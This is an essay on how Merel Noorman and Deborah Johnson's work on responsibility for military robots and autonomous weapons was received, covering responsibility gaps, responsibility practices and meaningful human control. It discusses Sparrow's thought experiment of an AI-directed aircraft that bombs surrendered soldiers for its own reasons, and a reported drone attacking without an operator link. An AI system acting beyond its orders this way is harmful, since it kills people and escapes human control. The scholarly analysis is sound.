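# The influence and reception of Merel Noorman's work on responsibility and autonomous weapons

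## What Noorman and Johnson argue about responsibility for military robots

Merel Noorman is a philosopher of technology who studies how people assign responsibility for what computers do. Noorman has a background in artificial intelligence and in science and technology studies, which examines how societies and technologies shape each other, and is associate professor of responsible AI at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences. Between 2012 and 2014, Noorman published a group of works on computing, military robots and autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention). Noorman wrote several of these works with Deborah Johnson, then professor of applied ethics at the University of Virginia. The works share the claim that people decide who is responsible for what a machine does through the rules, habits and expectations they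 build around it, and that the machine's design does not decide this for them.

The broadest of the works is Noorman's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), which replaced Kari Gwen Coleman's 2004 entry of the same title. Noorman alone wrote *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies* (2013), which contains the case study of American drones. *Negotiating Autonomy and Responsibility in Military Robots* (2014), written with Johnson, is about what roboticists mean by "autonomy". In *Responsibility practices in robotic warfare* (2014), Johnson and Noorman presented their shared position in Military Review, a US Army journal. The same year, they turned it into advice in *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents*, published in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine. "Artificial agents" is their term for programs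 and robots that carry out tasks for people with some independence, from search bots to drones.

The three parts of Noorman's encyclopedia entry cover how computing affects the usual conditions for responsibility, whether a computer could be a moral agent, and whether philosophers should rethink responsibility itself. The third part includes a subsection called "Responsibility as practice", which predates the 2023 revision. In revising the entry, Noorman added newer material, including a passage on meaningful human control.

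### Three conditions and a gap

In the encyclopedia entry, Noorman identifies three conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share. The person must have contributed causally to the outcome and had some control over events, been able to know and weigh the possible consequences, and been free to choose how to act.

Computers complicate the three conditions for responsibility, which are causal contribution, knowledge and freedom to act. Causal contribution is hard to trace when many people contributed to an outcome, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. Noorman's example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and any one of them alone might not have killed anyone. People can also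 lack the knowledge they need because they trust a system too much or understand it too little. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Two nearby warships had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but their captains did not dispute the Vincennes' identification because they assumed its Aegis defence system gave the crew better information. Automation reduces freedom to act when it takes away discretion, as when software applies fixed rules to benefit claims and officials can no longer make exceptions.

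These examples mostly concern backward-looking responsibility, which means being answerable or blameworthy for something that has already happened. Noorman also discusses forward-looking responsibility, the duty to see that something happens or is prevented. The argument about autonomous weapons began with blame, but Noorman and Johnson's reply relies heavily on duties that people take on in advance.

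Matthias named the worry about blame in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias starts from the ordinary arrangement, in which the operator answers for the consequences if a device works as specified, and the manufacturer does if it has a flaw. The operating manual marks the boundary, because it describes what the device will do and so gives the operator control of it. Machines that learn disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that records what terrain looks like and how hard it was to cross, steers by those records, and falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle acted on data it gathered after landing. In a second example, a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. Some learning systems work by trial and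 error while in use, so their mistakes are part of how they function rather than signs of a defect. Matthias concludes that in such cases nobody has enough control over the machine's actions to take responsibility for them, and that the traditional ways of assigning responsibility offend our sense of justice.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war. His central example is an aircraft directed by an artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does so for reasons of its own, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because of a malfunction or confused orders. Sparrow considers who could be blamed. The programmers may have warned buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets, and in any case a system that learns will make choices they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them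 would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer seems a better candidate, because officers are already held responsible for artillery shells that land off target. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, Sparrow thinks, the officer would be blamed for decisions someone or something else made. The remaining candidate is the machine, but people could hold it responsible only if they could punish it, which requires that it can suffer in a way that moves us.

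Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, whose commanders do not fully control them but who are too immature to bear the blame themselves. Because just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths it causes, Sparrow concludes that using these weapons would be unethical. An army that deployed them would wrong either the victims, if no one answered for their deaths, or the officer it blamed.

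### From autonomy to tasks

Noorman and Johnson begin their reply by examining what "autonomous" means. In moral philosophy, an autonomous being acts on its own reasons and could have chosen differently, which is why autonomy and responsibility usually go together. In *Don't Fear the Robots! Human Responsibility Will Keep Them in Check*, written for a general audience in Reason magazine, Johnson says that "autonomous" seems to be a metaphor when people apply it to machines. A thermostat also runs without supervision. Newer machines make more complicated decisions and learn as they go, but the process behind their behaviour is still radically different from human choice. In their joint paper on negotiating autonomy, Noorman and Johnson add that the metaphor lets writers treat a robot's autonomy as a black box and argue about its implications without looking at what engineers have built.

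Johnson finds three meanings of "autonomy" in reports from the US Department of Defense alone. A 2012 report defines it as a capability that makes some action of a system automatic or, "within programmed boundaries," self-governing. A 2011 roadmap reserves the word for systems whose designers have not specified every step towards the goal in advance. In a 2009 roadmap, it has more to do with collaboration, in which people and machines exchange information. Johnson and Noorman's *Recommendations* mentions the newest drones of the time, which engineers called autonomous because they could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by themselves, a task very different from picking targets in combat.

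None of these meanings implies that a machine has taken over anyone's moral role, so Noorman and Johnson argue that questions about responsibility can focus on which tasks people have handed to the robot rather than on whether it is autonomous. In Johnson's breakdown of a drone mission, people decide to send the aircraft to an area, and it flies there and sends back images. People then judge whether there are proper targets in the area, whether the evidence that no civilians are present is good enough, and whether to attack. The drone carries out the attack. The tasks could be divided differently, and a machine could even do all of them. People would still have chosen to delegate the tasks, designed how the machine performs them or set the limits within which it decides, and judged it reliable enough to use.

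This objection applies more directly to Sparrow's argument than to the other original argument. Sparrow says that when an agent acts autonomously, no one else can be responsible for what it does. That is true of persons, but applying it to a targeting program requires a separate argument. Sparrow acknowledges that "autonomous" often means only that a weapon can be fired and left to find its target, and says that such weapons raise no new ethical questions, so the two sides do not disagree about the carrier-landing drone. Sparrow directs the argument at future systems with something closer to aims of their own.

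Matthias's argument is harder to answer by looking at words, because the Mars vehicle can cause trouble just by being unpredictable, without having moral autonomy. Johnson and Noorman reply that if a responsibility gap ever opens, the cause will be "human decisions to deploy technologies without knowing how they will behave." They argue that people will understand such a machine at some level even if they cannot predict each action, and must then decide whether it is safe and reliable enough for the job. To release a machine for which no one is answerable, people would have to choose both to trust a particular learning algorithm and to do without social practices that assign responsibility to human decision makers.

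Matthias partly accepts this. Discussing a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no specialist is available, he remarks in a footnote that society as a whole decides to use a risky technology because it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. But he thinks abstaining from learning machines is unrealistic, and notes that where no particular person is at fault, as in some accidents, society spreads the cost through taxes and insurance. Johnson and Noorman think the choice of whether to use such machines is still open and that identifiable people are making it. The crux is whether a decision to deploy, made by many people under pressure to use the technology, is enough to make any of them answerable for what the machine later does.

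### Responsibility practices and the American drones

The last step of the argument is that people reach the answers through what Noorman calls "responsibility practices", the established ways in which they assign duties, expect explanations, and blame, punish or excuse one another. Some are formal, such as military codes and court decisions, and others are informal, such as a colleague's complaint. Johnson and Noorman describe how a new engineer learns them from manuals, procedures, managers, and unwritten rules picked up over time. Taking the job counts as accepting its duties, and an engineer who neglects them can expect a reprimand, perhaps at the annual evaluation. Where practices are unsettled, people disagree about whom to blame. If a search engine returns pornography, for example, some will blame the person searching and others the designers or the website's owner.

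New technology unsettles stable practices. In a 2013 article, Noorman uses the introduction of unmanned aerial vehicles, or drones, as an example, focusing on negotiations within the US Armed Forces. These concerned what the technology should do and what it meant, and at the same time how to interpret responsibility and how best to assign it. Noorman argues that these questions are connected because deciding what a drone is for partly determines what its operators and their commanders are responsible for.

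The changes affected most levels of the organisation. According to Johnson and Noorman, pilots had to learn new skills, commanders had to develop new strategies, and the way the forces made decisions changed significantly. New procedures and protocols followed, along with new practices for assigning responsibility. For example, the operator of an aircraft that flies between waypoints by itself under normal conditions is still responsible for stepping in when conditions become irregular. The operator therefore now has a duty to watch the aircraft and understand its status at every moment. Meeting that duty requires a suitable display and suitable training, which other people in the chain are responsible for providing.

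Drones also directly affect the conditions for responsibility. A pilot at a ground station half a world away may never know the people the mission affects, and Noorman warns in the encyclopedia entry that such distance can weaken a person's sense of responsibility and understanding of what their actions mean. But remote systems also give operators information they would otherwise lack, such as a view over the next hill. Which effect is stronger depends partly on what the armed forces require of their crews.

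The negotiation also went on outside the military. Johnson and Noorman took the growing argument in the American media about drone warfare as a sign that in 2014 the country was still working out the norms, policies and laws for these aircraft. The case supports their claim that people reassign duties when technology changes. It is weaker evidence about autonomous weapons, because Sparrow's problem starts when people give up control. In the drone missions Johnson describes, people still chose the targets and decided whether to attack, so the armed forces were redistributing duties among people who kept most of the control.

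### How responsibility is assigned and how it should be

Some of these claims are descriptive. People assign responsibility through practices, engineers and officers and the public help change those practices, and no technology forces a particular result. Someone could accept all of this and still think a given practice is unjust.

Other claims are about what ought to happen. The *Recommendations* rest on one overarching principle, that responsibility for the behaviour of artificial agents "resides with human beings." Johnson and Noorman word this as a fact but use it as a commitment, which they want people to recognise publicly and let guide development. On their own account it could hardly be a plain fact, since Johnson grants that future generations might decide that no human is responsible for an autonomous system because the benefits outweigh the risks. Johnson insists only that the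 technology would not have compelled them to decide this. Johnson similarly mixes fact and obligation in writing that we "would (or should)" hold responsible a designer or user who releases a dangerous and unpredictable system, and much of the argument depends on the words in brackets.

The distinction matters because the gap that Matthias and Sparrow describe is a gap in justified blame. Noorman argues in the 2013 article that whether people "are and will be considered to be responsible" for robots is the outcome of negotiation. This is very plausible as a claim about whom others will consider responsible, but it doesn't close the gap. An army can always name an officer, and Sparrow's complaint was that naming one might be unfair. The *Recommendations* makes the stronger claim that the practices in a given setting determine who is in fact responsible for what happens there. If that is right,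 no judgment about blame is wholly independent of the practices, and people can close the gap by building better ones. But the paper then needs to explain what makes one practice better than another.

Noorman and Johnson have a partial answer to Sparrow. Telling people their duties beforehand, and giving them the means to carry them out, is fairer than looking for a culprit afterwards. An officer who knew that a weapon was unpredictable, was free to keep it out of use, and had accepted the duty of deciding would have less reason to complain than an officer for whom none of this was true. This argument draws on the three conditions in the encyclopedia entry, but uses them as a standard for designing institutions. The answer is only partial because the officer would still be held responsible for a choice the weapon made. Noorman has since kept to this position. In a 2025 introduction to a volume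 on Johnson's work, Noorman and Verdicchio call humans the only full moral agents "for now" and include the attribution of responsibility among the things humans must discuss and negotiate.

### What the authors recommend

The *Recommendations* came out of a project funded by the US National Science Foundation. Johnson and Noorman tested a draft with a small group of experts in robotics, computer science, philosophy, ethics, law and policy before publication. They address their advice to developers and users, and also to managers, financiers, journalists and policy makers, since all of these groups influence what people build and how others understand it.

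Noorman and Johnson give two pieces of advice on dividing tasks between humans and machines. The first is to treat an artificial agent as a sociotechnical system, that is, the device together with the people and social arrangements that make it work. A driverless car depends on roads, traffic law, and the people who decide when it is safe enough to sell. Someone who looks only at the software will miss these people and may conclude that nobody is responsible. The second is to specify what a machine does on its own when calling it autonomous, because the word alone obscures who is supposed to monitor what. They offer no formula for the best division of labour, but they require that the machine be reliable and safe enough for its tasks, and that any human who keeps a supervisory role be able to carry it out.

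In the Military Review article, Johnson and Noorman describe responsibility as a set of practices built on the distribution of tasks, so people's duties depend on the tasks they are given. The *Recommendations* show how this works for a robot that finds its own way around a hospital to deliver remote care. Its engineers must ensure that it meets its specifications and endangers nobody, and the design team must have tested it adequately. The staff must use it as intended. The hospital must train the people who operate and maintain it, and whoever bought it should have checked that it would fit the hospital's procedures. Most of these duties are forward-looking, but when something goes wrong, an investigator can also use them to identify whom to question, which partly eases the problem of many hands.

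Duties on paper achieve little unless other people enforce them through responsibility practices. For the people inside a system, Johnson points to job descriptions, training and the organisation's culture. For the system as a whole, these practices include legal liability, insurance and public criticism, from which manufacturers and armed forces learn what they will have to answer for. Johnson and Noorman want people to examine such practices case by case, asking what counts as blameworthy in a given organisation and when someone must account for their conduct.

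Johnson and Noorman's remaining piece of advice, perhaps the most pressing for weapons, is that designers should consider features that affect responsibility while the technology is still early in development. They note that engineers had been developing unmanned aircraft for more than fifty years before the discussion of responsibility gathered pace, and that it did so largely because armed forces were already using the aircraft. By then, earlier design decisions may have ruled out some ways of assigning responsibility. For example, a vehicle that records its own operation lets investigators reconstruct an accident and decide who should account for it, and a well-designed interface can help a drone operator act responsibly.

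## How the debate over responsibility gaps in autonomous weapons received the argument

Philosophers who write about responsibility gaps have received Noorman and Johnson's argument unevenly. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, lists Noorman and Johnson's article on the autonomy of military robots among nine notable contributions on the military side of the problem. In a later note, Königs recommends it again, along with an article by Thomas Hellström, as a helpful discussion of what makes a system autonomous. Königs does not include Noorman and Johnson in a list of writers who deny that gaps occur, which is fair because they say only that any gap would result from human decisions. However, Königs does not discuss the article's argument about responsibility in these notes.

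*The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2023) surveys the whole debate over lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) but cites neither Noorman nor Deborah Johnson. (The Johnson in the bibliography is A. M. Johnson, who, with a co-author, argued that such weapons' decisions are merely delayed human decisions.) Oimann, a philosopher at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels, sorts writers by whether they think gaps exist, whether they consider them a new moral problem, and whether they think anyone can close them. Noorman and Johnson have views on at least the first and last of these questions, so they would have fitted this classification. The writers whose objections matter most for Noorman and Johnson's argument were responding to other people.

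### Johnson's argument beyond weapons

In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, Johnson (2014) asks whether there could be a machine, military or civilian, for which no human is responsible. The article appeared online in May 2014 and in print in the Journal of Business Ethics in 2015, which is why Königs dates it to 2015. Johnson defends Richard De George's claim, from his 2003 book on the ethics of information technology in business, that only the people who build, program, run, own or manage computers can be morally responsible for the results. A machine that no one could control because of what it had learned would seem to be a counterexample.

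Several replies to Matthias and Sparrow had already appeared, and Johnson argues that they concede too much. Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini had denied that people must control an outcome before others may fairly hold them responsible for it. Johnson notes that strict liability already makes people answer for harm they could not control. Nagenborg and colleagues had argued that responsibility for unpredictable machines comes with being an engineer. Other writers wanted to program machines to behave ethically. Johnson objects that these replies change either the technology or the concept of responsibility, without challenging the way of thinking that makes machines for which no human is responsible look inevitable.

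Johnson draws on science and technology studies to question whether a responsibility gap is inevitable. A technology's history looks like a straight line only in hindsight. During development, engineers, funders, regulators, manufacturers, journalists and the public pull it in different directions, and any of them can affect which design is adopted. In 2014 nobody knew whether the makers of driverless cars would manage to program them for crashes, or would persuade regulators and the public that the cars were safe enough. For military robots, Johnson cites a 2012 Department of Defense report that favoured machines which support human decisions over machines with more autonomy. Johnson thinks talk of an inevitable gap also influences development, because it gets people used to the idea and distracts them from designing machines that someone can answer for.

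As in the work with Noorman, Johnson treats using a machine that nobody can control and holding no human accountable for it as separate decisions. To explain the second, Johnson uses a definition of accountability from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. Under this definition, an actor must explain its conduct to a forum, such as an employer or the public, which may ask questions, pass judgment and impose consequences. After an accident, several groups may each have to account for their contribution. In the future, people could hold manufacturers, several parties at once, robots or no one accountable. Johnson would keep humans accountable, to maintain pressure on developers to make their machines safe and reliable.

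Johnson and the gap theorists risk talking past each other over that definition. Königs also takes the gap to concern accountability, but uses the word to mean that others can justly blame or praise a person, so a gap exists when a system's autonomy makes it unfair to blame anyone for what the system did. An engineer can owe the public a full explanation of a fatal error, and give it, without deserving blame. The arrangements Johnson describes can secure that explanation but cannot ensure that anyone deserves blame.

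### Whether designers' duties close the gap

Oimann separates easy cases from hard ones. A programmer who sets a weapon to attack civilians has used it as a tool for a crime and is responsible. In a hard case, the weapon causes harm although no one acted intentionally or carelessly. According to Oimann, people who believe in the responsibility gap mean only that no individual user of the weapon, whether operator, commander or political authority, can fairly bear backward-looking moral responsibility for the outcome. On this definition, critics who point to somebody else's duties have missed the problem.

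Oimann criticises Köhler, Roughley and Sauer, who said that people can always hold responsible whoever risked the harm or contributed to it, and Marino and Tamburrini, who relied on the forward-looking duties of computer scientists, engineers and organisations. Oimann replies that one kind of responsibility does not replace another. A manufacturer's responsibility for making a weapon safe has never relieved the soldier of responsibility for using it, so it cannot replace the soldier's responsibility when that is missing. Designers of autonomous weapons make some of the targeting decisions that users alone once made, so they may count partly as users. But critics of responsibility gaps would then need to explain how an engineer is to blame for a particular death, and Oimann finds that they have not done so.

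Oimann does not name Noorman or Deborah Johnson here, but the objection fits them closely. In their example of a hospital robot, engineers, staff, trainers and buyers all have duties, most of them forward-looking, and a careful hospital could see that every duty is met and the robot could still injure a patient. Noorman and Johnson also advise having vehicles record their own operation, but Oimann says that tracing every link between cause and effect identifies who contributed to a harm without settling whether any of them deserves blame. Agreements made in advance about who will pay compensate victims, but they do not satisfy the wish to see the right person punished. When no such person exists, the philosopher John Danaher calls the result a "retribution gap".

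The best reply appeals to the commander's control. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, disputes the assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, explain Himmelreich's point by distinguishing between controlling a harm and controlling the risk of it. A commander may be able to control the risk even without being able to control the harm.

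Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, make a similar argument using the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver had no control of the car during the seizure, but is responsible because they knew a seizure was possible, weighed the risk and chose to drive. Lauwaert and Oimann argue that a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon, aware that it may kill civilians, is in the same position. They also compare the commander to an officer who arms a child soldier, and they think most people would hold the officer responsible for the civilians the child kills. Sparrow had used child soldiers to support the opposite conclusion about commanders.

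Lauwaert and Oimann do not cite Noorman or Johnson either, but they provide the step from duties to blame that Noorman and Johnson's argument needs. On their account, people who fail in a duty that comes with their role become candidates for blame, and users have a duty to consider what the things they use might do. A commander who did not know what a weapon could do may therefore have failed in that duty, in which case the ignorance would not be an excuse.

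Königs argues that a responsibility gap can open only where nobody was careless or malicious. In one example, an engineer sends out a highly autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate its risks, and it injures bystanders. The vehicle's autonomy does not excuse the engineer. Königs then challenges believers in the gap to describe conduct that would be blameworthy if an ordinary machine had done the damage but is blameless because an autonomous one did. If they cannot, the responsibility practices that Noorman and Johnson recommend would cover most cases, since such practices help to define what counts as careless in each role.

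Lauwaert and Oimann's argument implies that even a commander who took every precaution is answerable for a risk they knowingly took. Oimann's survey also describes a different view, from Simpson and Müller, who compare a death that occurs despite such precautions to the collapse of a bridge in a storm so rare that the builders reasonably did not design for it. No one might be responsible for that collapse. Oimann thinks that treating the death as an accident explains the responsibility gap away.

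### Machines that learn

Many of Noorman and Johnson's examples are of automation that follows a plan, such as drones that fly between waypoints or land on an aircraft carrier. An account built on these examples may not fit learning weapons. Oimann notes that investigators can afterwards trace why a pre-programmed system acted as it did, whereas a learning weapon, like Matthias's Mars vehicle, also acts on data it gathers in use. Oimann mentions the Kargu-2, a drone that uses machine learning to classify objects. A UN panel reported that it may have hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya without a data link to an operator.

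Oimann is mainly concerned with how this affects commanders. Officers ordinarily train their subordinates, but other people largely determine how a learning weapon behaves, and battlefields are too chaotic for anyone to predict its behavior in practice. Blaming a commander fairly would require showing that the commander knew, or should have known, that using the weapon could lead to the bad outcome. Oimann thinks it would be very hard to establish how much the commander should have known. Without this, commanders may be blamed merely for their place in the chain of command. Oimann directs the criticism at writers who rely on command responsibility, the legal doctrine that makes superiors answer for their subordinates' crimes, and not at Noorman or Johnson. But it also affects their argument, because they derive people's duties from the way tasks are divided, and if nobody can say how the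 machine will carry out its task, it is hard to say what its supervisor should watch for.

Johnson's article deals directly with learning machines. Engineers can design them to be transparent and well within human control, or opaque, or controllable at some levels and not at others, so people choose how opaque they are. Johnson adds in a footnote that many technologies are already incomprehensible to some people and not to others, so a claim that "nobody" understands a machine should specify who is meant by "nobody". This answers Matthias well but answers Oimann only in part, because the commander may have had no say in the design. If the designers must account for the opacity, the objection about designers' duties applies again.

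Lauwaert and Oimann give a better answer, which is that a user cannot tell whether, where or when an autonomous weapon will go wrong, but the kinds of accident are limited and some, such as killing civilians and destroying their homes, are foreseeable. If knowing the kind of harm is enough for responsibility, the weapon's ability to learn changes little. It matters more if fairness also requires some idea of how likely the harm is, because a weapon that changes in use may no longer have the error rate that engineers measured in tests. The stricter requirement seems closer to how people judge ordinary risks, since they would judge a driver who has seizures every week much more harshly than one whose last seizure was twenty years ago.

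Lauwaert and Oimann accept that a responsibility gap remains possible where the consequences are unforeseeable. Noorman and Johnson usually reply that someone still chose to deploy the weapon. That reply is persuasive when everyone knew the weapon was unpredictable, but much less so when it passed every reasonable test and then failed in a way no one had imagined.

### Whether practices make people responsible

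Oimann and Tollon argue that the debate has stalled over a disagreement much older than AI, which they trace to Peter Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment". Before Strawson, philosophers commonly assumed that facts about a person, such as whether they could have done otherwise, determine whether they are responsible, and that others should blame or excuse them accordingly. On a widespread reading, Strawson reversed this order, arguing that the practice of holding one another responsible, including emotions such as resentment, determines who is responsible.

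Oimann and Tollon sort seven authors by whether they take capacities, such as control, or practices to be more basic. Sparrow and Heather Roff start from capacities and conclude that there is a responsibility gap. Danaher, Steven Kraaijeveld and Himmelreich also start from capacities but are sceptical of the gap. Daniel Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh start from practices and see no gap. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who starts from practices and believes there is a gap.

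Oimann and Tollon do not mention Noorman. They list Johnson in a note, with Himmelreich and Joanna Bryson, among those who argue that the traditional conditions for responsibility are met after all. This looks like a misclassification, because Johnson does not try to show that commanders or engineers have enough control, and even credits Santoro and colleagues with recognising that control is not essential. Johnson argues that norms and expectations constitute the arrangements under which people are responsible. Writers who ground responsibility in changing practices belong with Tigard and Coeckelbergh under Oimann and Tollon's own test. Johnson might even come close to the position they found empty, since Johnson allows that people could one day agree that no human is responsible for some machine.

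Practices can be mistaken, which is a problem for putting them first. Oimann and Tollon observe that if most people began to hold young children morally responsible, it would be absurd to conclude that the children really were. Königs raises a related problem in a note on Köhler and colleagues. If the gap were only a shortcoming of existing practices, people could close it by reforming them, but many who worry about the gap fear that nobody bears the responsibility at all. Königs does not apply this point to Noorman and Johnson, whose article comes up in the next note.

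A growing number of psychological studies find that people tend to attribute moral responsibility to robots. Oimann and Tollon think this evidence threatens practice-first views most, because defenders of those views would have to take blaming robots seriously. Noorman and Johnson would not welcome that, since they hold as a principle that responsibility for artificial agents stays with humans. Johnson had already objected, in response to Hellström's work, that a human tendency to assign responsibility to robots does not justify doing so. The objection is sound, but only someone who thinks that practices must meet a further standard can make it.

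Noorman and Johnson's best response is to treat neither practices nor facts as more basic. Defenders of practice-first views usually add that blame must be fitting, and Oimann and Tollon recommend Michael McKenna's theory, in which neither being responsible nor holding someone responsible is more basic. Noorman's work suits such a view because practices can change the facts on which responsibility depends. A rule that gives commanders a weapon's test results and the right to refuse it helps ensure that commanders who use the weapon know the risk and choose to take it, while a rule that only puts their name on a form does not. On this view, practices would help make people responsible, but critics could still object to a practice that blames someone who had no knowledge or no choice. Noorman and Johnson would have to give up the claim that the practices in a setting determine by themselves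 who is responsible there, but they could keep nearly all of their advice.

### Recent positions

Lauwaert and Oimann conclude that autonomous machines do not necessarily create a gap, and that a gap would not necessarily be a moral problem. One purpose of blame is to prevent the harm from happening again, and a programmer may achieve that by repairing the system. Another is to affirm the victim's dignity, which a funeral can also do. The point about funerals is less convincing for war, because a funeral expresses what the mourners think of the dead, while relatives may want an acknowledgement from the army that did the killing.

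Bo's position in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* is closer to Noorman and Johnson's, though Bo cites neither of them. Bo, an international lawyer, was replying in 2025 to Kevin Jon Heller, who had argued that autonomous weapons ("AWS") would identify targets more accurately than soldiers and that the law already leaves many wartime mistakes unpunished. Bo agrees that current law has a gap but denies that it is inevitable. Bo argues that comparing human errors with machine errors is misleading because armed forces use people and machines together. Noorman takes the same view of sociotechnical systems in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

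Bo gives the example of Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as targets. A source told +972 Magazine that personnel typically spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to check that the target was male. A mistaken strike may then have several causes, including the data, assumptions about which behaviour marks a combatant, the software and the hurried officer. Bo also reports that many states now treat teams of humans and machines as their default way of using military AI. This supports Johnson's view that development need not move towards ever greater machine autonomy, but it has not made responsibility easy to assign. Noorman and Johnson require that human supervisors be able to do their job, and the officers who formally approve Lavender's targets can hardly do it in 20 seconds.

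They also leave it to people to decide whether a machine is reliable enough, and Bo gives reasons to doubt that anyone can yet judge this well for weapons. States have not agreed on how much error is tolerable, and an accuracy rate measured on one sample of data may not hold in a new conflict.

Bo wants criminal law to adapt. Courts would have to decide who launches an attack when software helps select the target. They would probably rely less on whether someone intended to hit civilians and more on whether that person knew the risk or failed to supervise. They would also have to ask what developers and users could foresee. When Bo wrote, no one had prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI targeting system, so these ideas remain untested. In Noorman's terms, Bo is asking states to rebuild a formal responsibility practice around machines they already use. But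 a criminal court needs a particular person who deserves punishment, as Sparrow did, and dividing duties among programmers, commanders and operators does not guarantee that there will be one.

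## How the theory of meaningful human control used the work

In the 2010s, campaigners and diplomats who wanted limits on autonomous weapons began to call for "meaningful human control". They meant that people, not computers, should stay in control of decisions to use lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. Many states and scholars accepted the principle, but policy makers and engineers had no detailed theory of what it required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, both philosophers at Delft University of Technology, set out to supply one. Later writers on the subject, including Noorman, take their account as a starting point.

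### One citation in a list

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Noorman once, in a list of authors who had asked how far people can and should remain responsible for automated systems. The list is grouped by technology: military robots, computers, self-driving cars and healthcare robots. Noorman appears under computers, near Helen Nissenbaum and a 2005 article by Deborah Johnson and Thomas Powers. The citation, "Noorman, 2014", refers to the summer 2014 edition of the encyclopedia entry, a survey of computing, though a reader could mistake it for one of Noorman's military papers from that year. The article is about autonomous weapons, but its bibliography includes none of Noorman's papers on military robots.

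In the next sentence, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that these researchers "have not yet utilized" what philosophers of moral responsibility have worked out about control. They credit the literature with asking the right question but criticize it for this omission. On most theories, whether someone is responsible for what a machine does depends on whether that person controlled it in the right way. Without an account of what the right way is, writers can describe how computers make responsibility harder to assign, but they cannot say when a person still has enough control.

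The criticism is fair to Noorman's encyclopedia entry, which makes control a condition for responsibility without saying what control consists of. It would also be partly fair to the military papers, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not discuss. In those papers, Noorman and Johnson leave the concept of control largely unanalysed, although they knew of work on designing for control. Their 2014 recommendations in Technology and Society Magazine include, as one strategy among several, designing systems to help the people who control them act responsibly.

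### Guidance control, tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes. If responsibility depended on a special human power to escape causation, handing a decision to a machine might by itself end responsibility for it. Compatibilists look instead at how a decision comes about, so they need not accept this conclusion.

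The theory they adapt comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. Fischer and Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action if they have "guidance control" over it, which has two conditions. First, the process that leads to the action must respond to reasons well enough that a strong reason to act otherwise would often lead the person to do so. A person with agoraphobia may see that someone in the street needs help, and agree that they ought to go out, but be unable to because of the phobia. Second, the process must be the person's own, which excludes brainwashing and similar manipulation. To own a process, people must see that their decisions affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for the effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has chosen to rely on chance and is still responsible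 for the result.

Fischer and Ravizza meant processes inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to a system of people and devices, so that a weapon, its interface and its operators together form the process through which people act. Each of Fischer and Ravizza's conditions then becomes a design requirement.

"Tracking" replaces responsiveness to reasons. It requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. What the system would have done in other circumstances matters as much as what it did. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error. Researchers then found that it was relying on snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A targeting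 system could likewise have an excellent record for bad reasons, and its commanders would not have the control they thought they had.

"Tracing" replaces ownership and requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The term comes from cases such as the drunk driver, who cannot drive responsibly at the moment of the crash but was responsible earlier, when choosing to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply it across several people. If a pilot cannot override a collision-avoidance system in time, responsibility may lead back to the pilot's failure to check the system before flying, or to designers who made that check too hard.

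Neither condition requires an operator to approve each attack, and neither guarantees good conduct. If a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack, the weapon is still under meaningful human control on this theory, because it does what the commander wants for the commander's reasons, and the commander is plainly culpable.

### Responsibility without control

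Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn against naming a responsible person where the conditions for control are missing. They argue that this may be unfair and hard for courts to enforce, even if there is strong political will to hold somebody answerable, because criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. The warning is not directed at Noorman or Johnson, but it applies to their claim that the practices in a setting determine who is responsible there, since a settled practice can blame people who lack control.

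Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's discussion of NATO procedures shows how far they agree with Noorman and Johnson. Mark Roorda had argued that commanders keep control of autonomous weapons if they follow NATO's existing targeting process, even when no one supervises the attack itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control need not be close in space or time, and that social and legal practices help to make people legitimate targets of blame. They add that whether someone counts as being in control depends partly on that person's place in a recognised structure of duties. They therefore consider an appropriate system of rules a necessary part of meaningful human control. This view, which they reach through Roorda's argument, is close to what Johnson and Noorman told the US Army in 2014.

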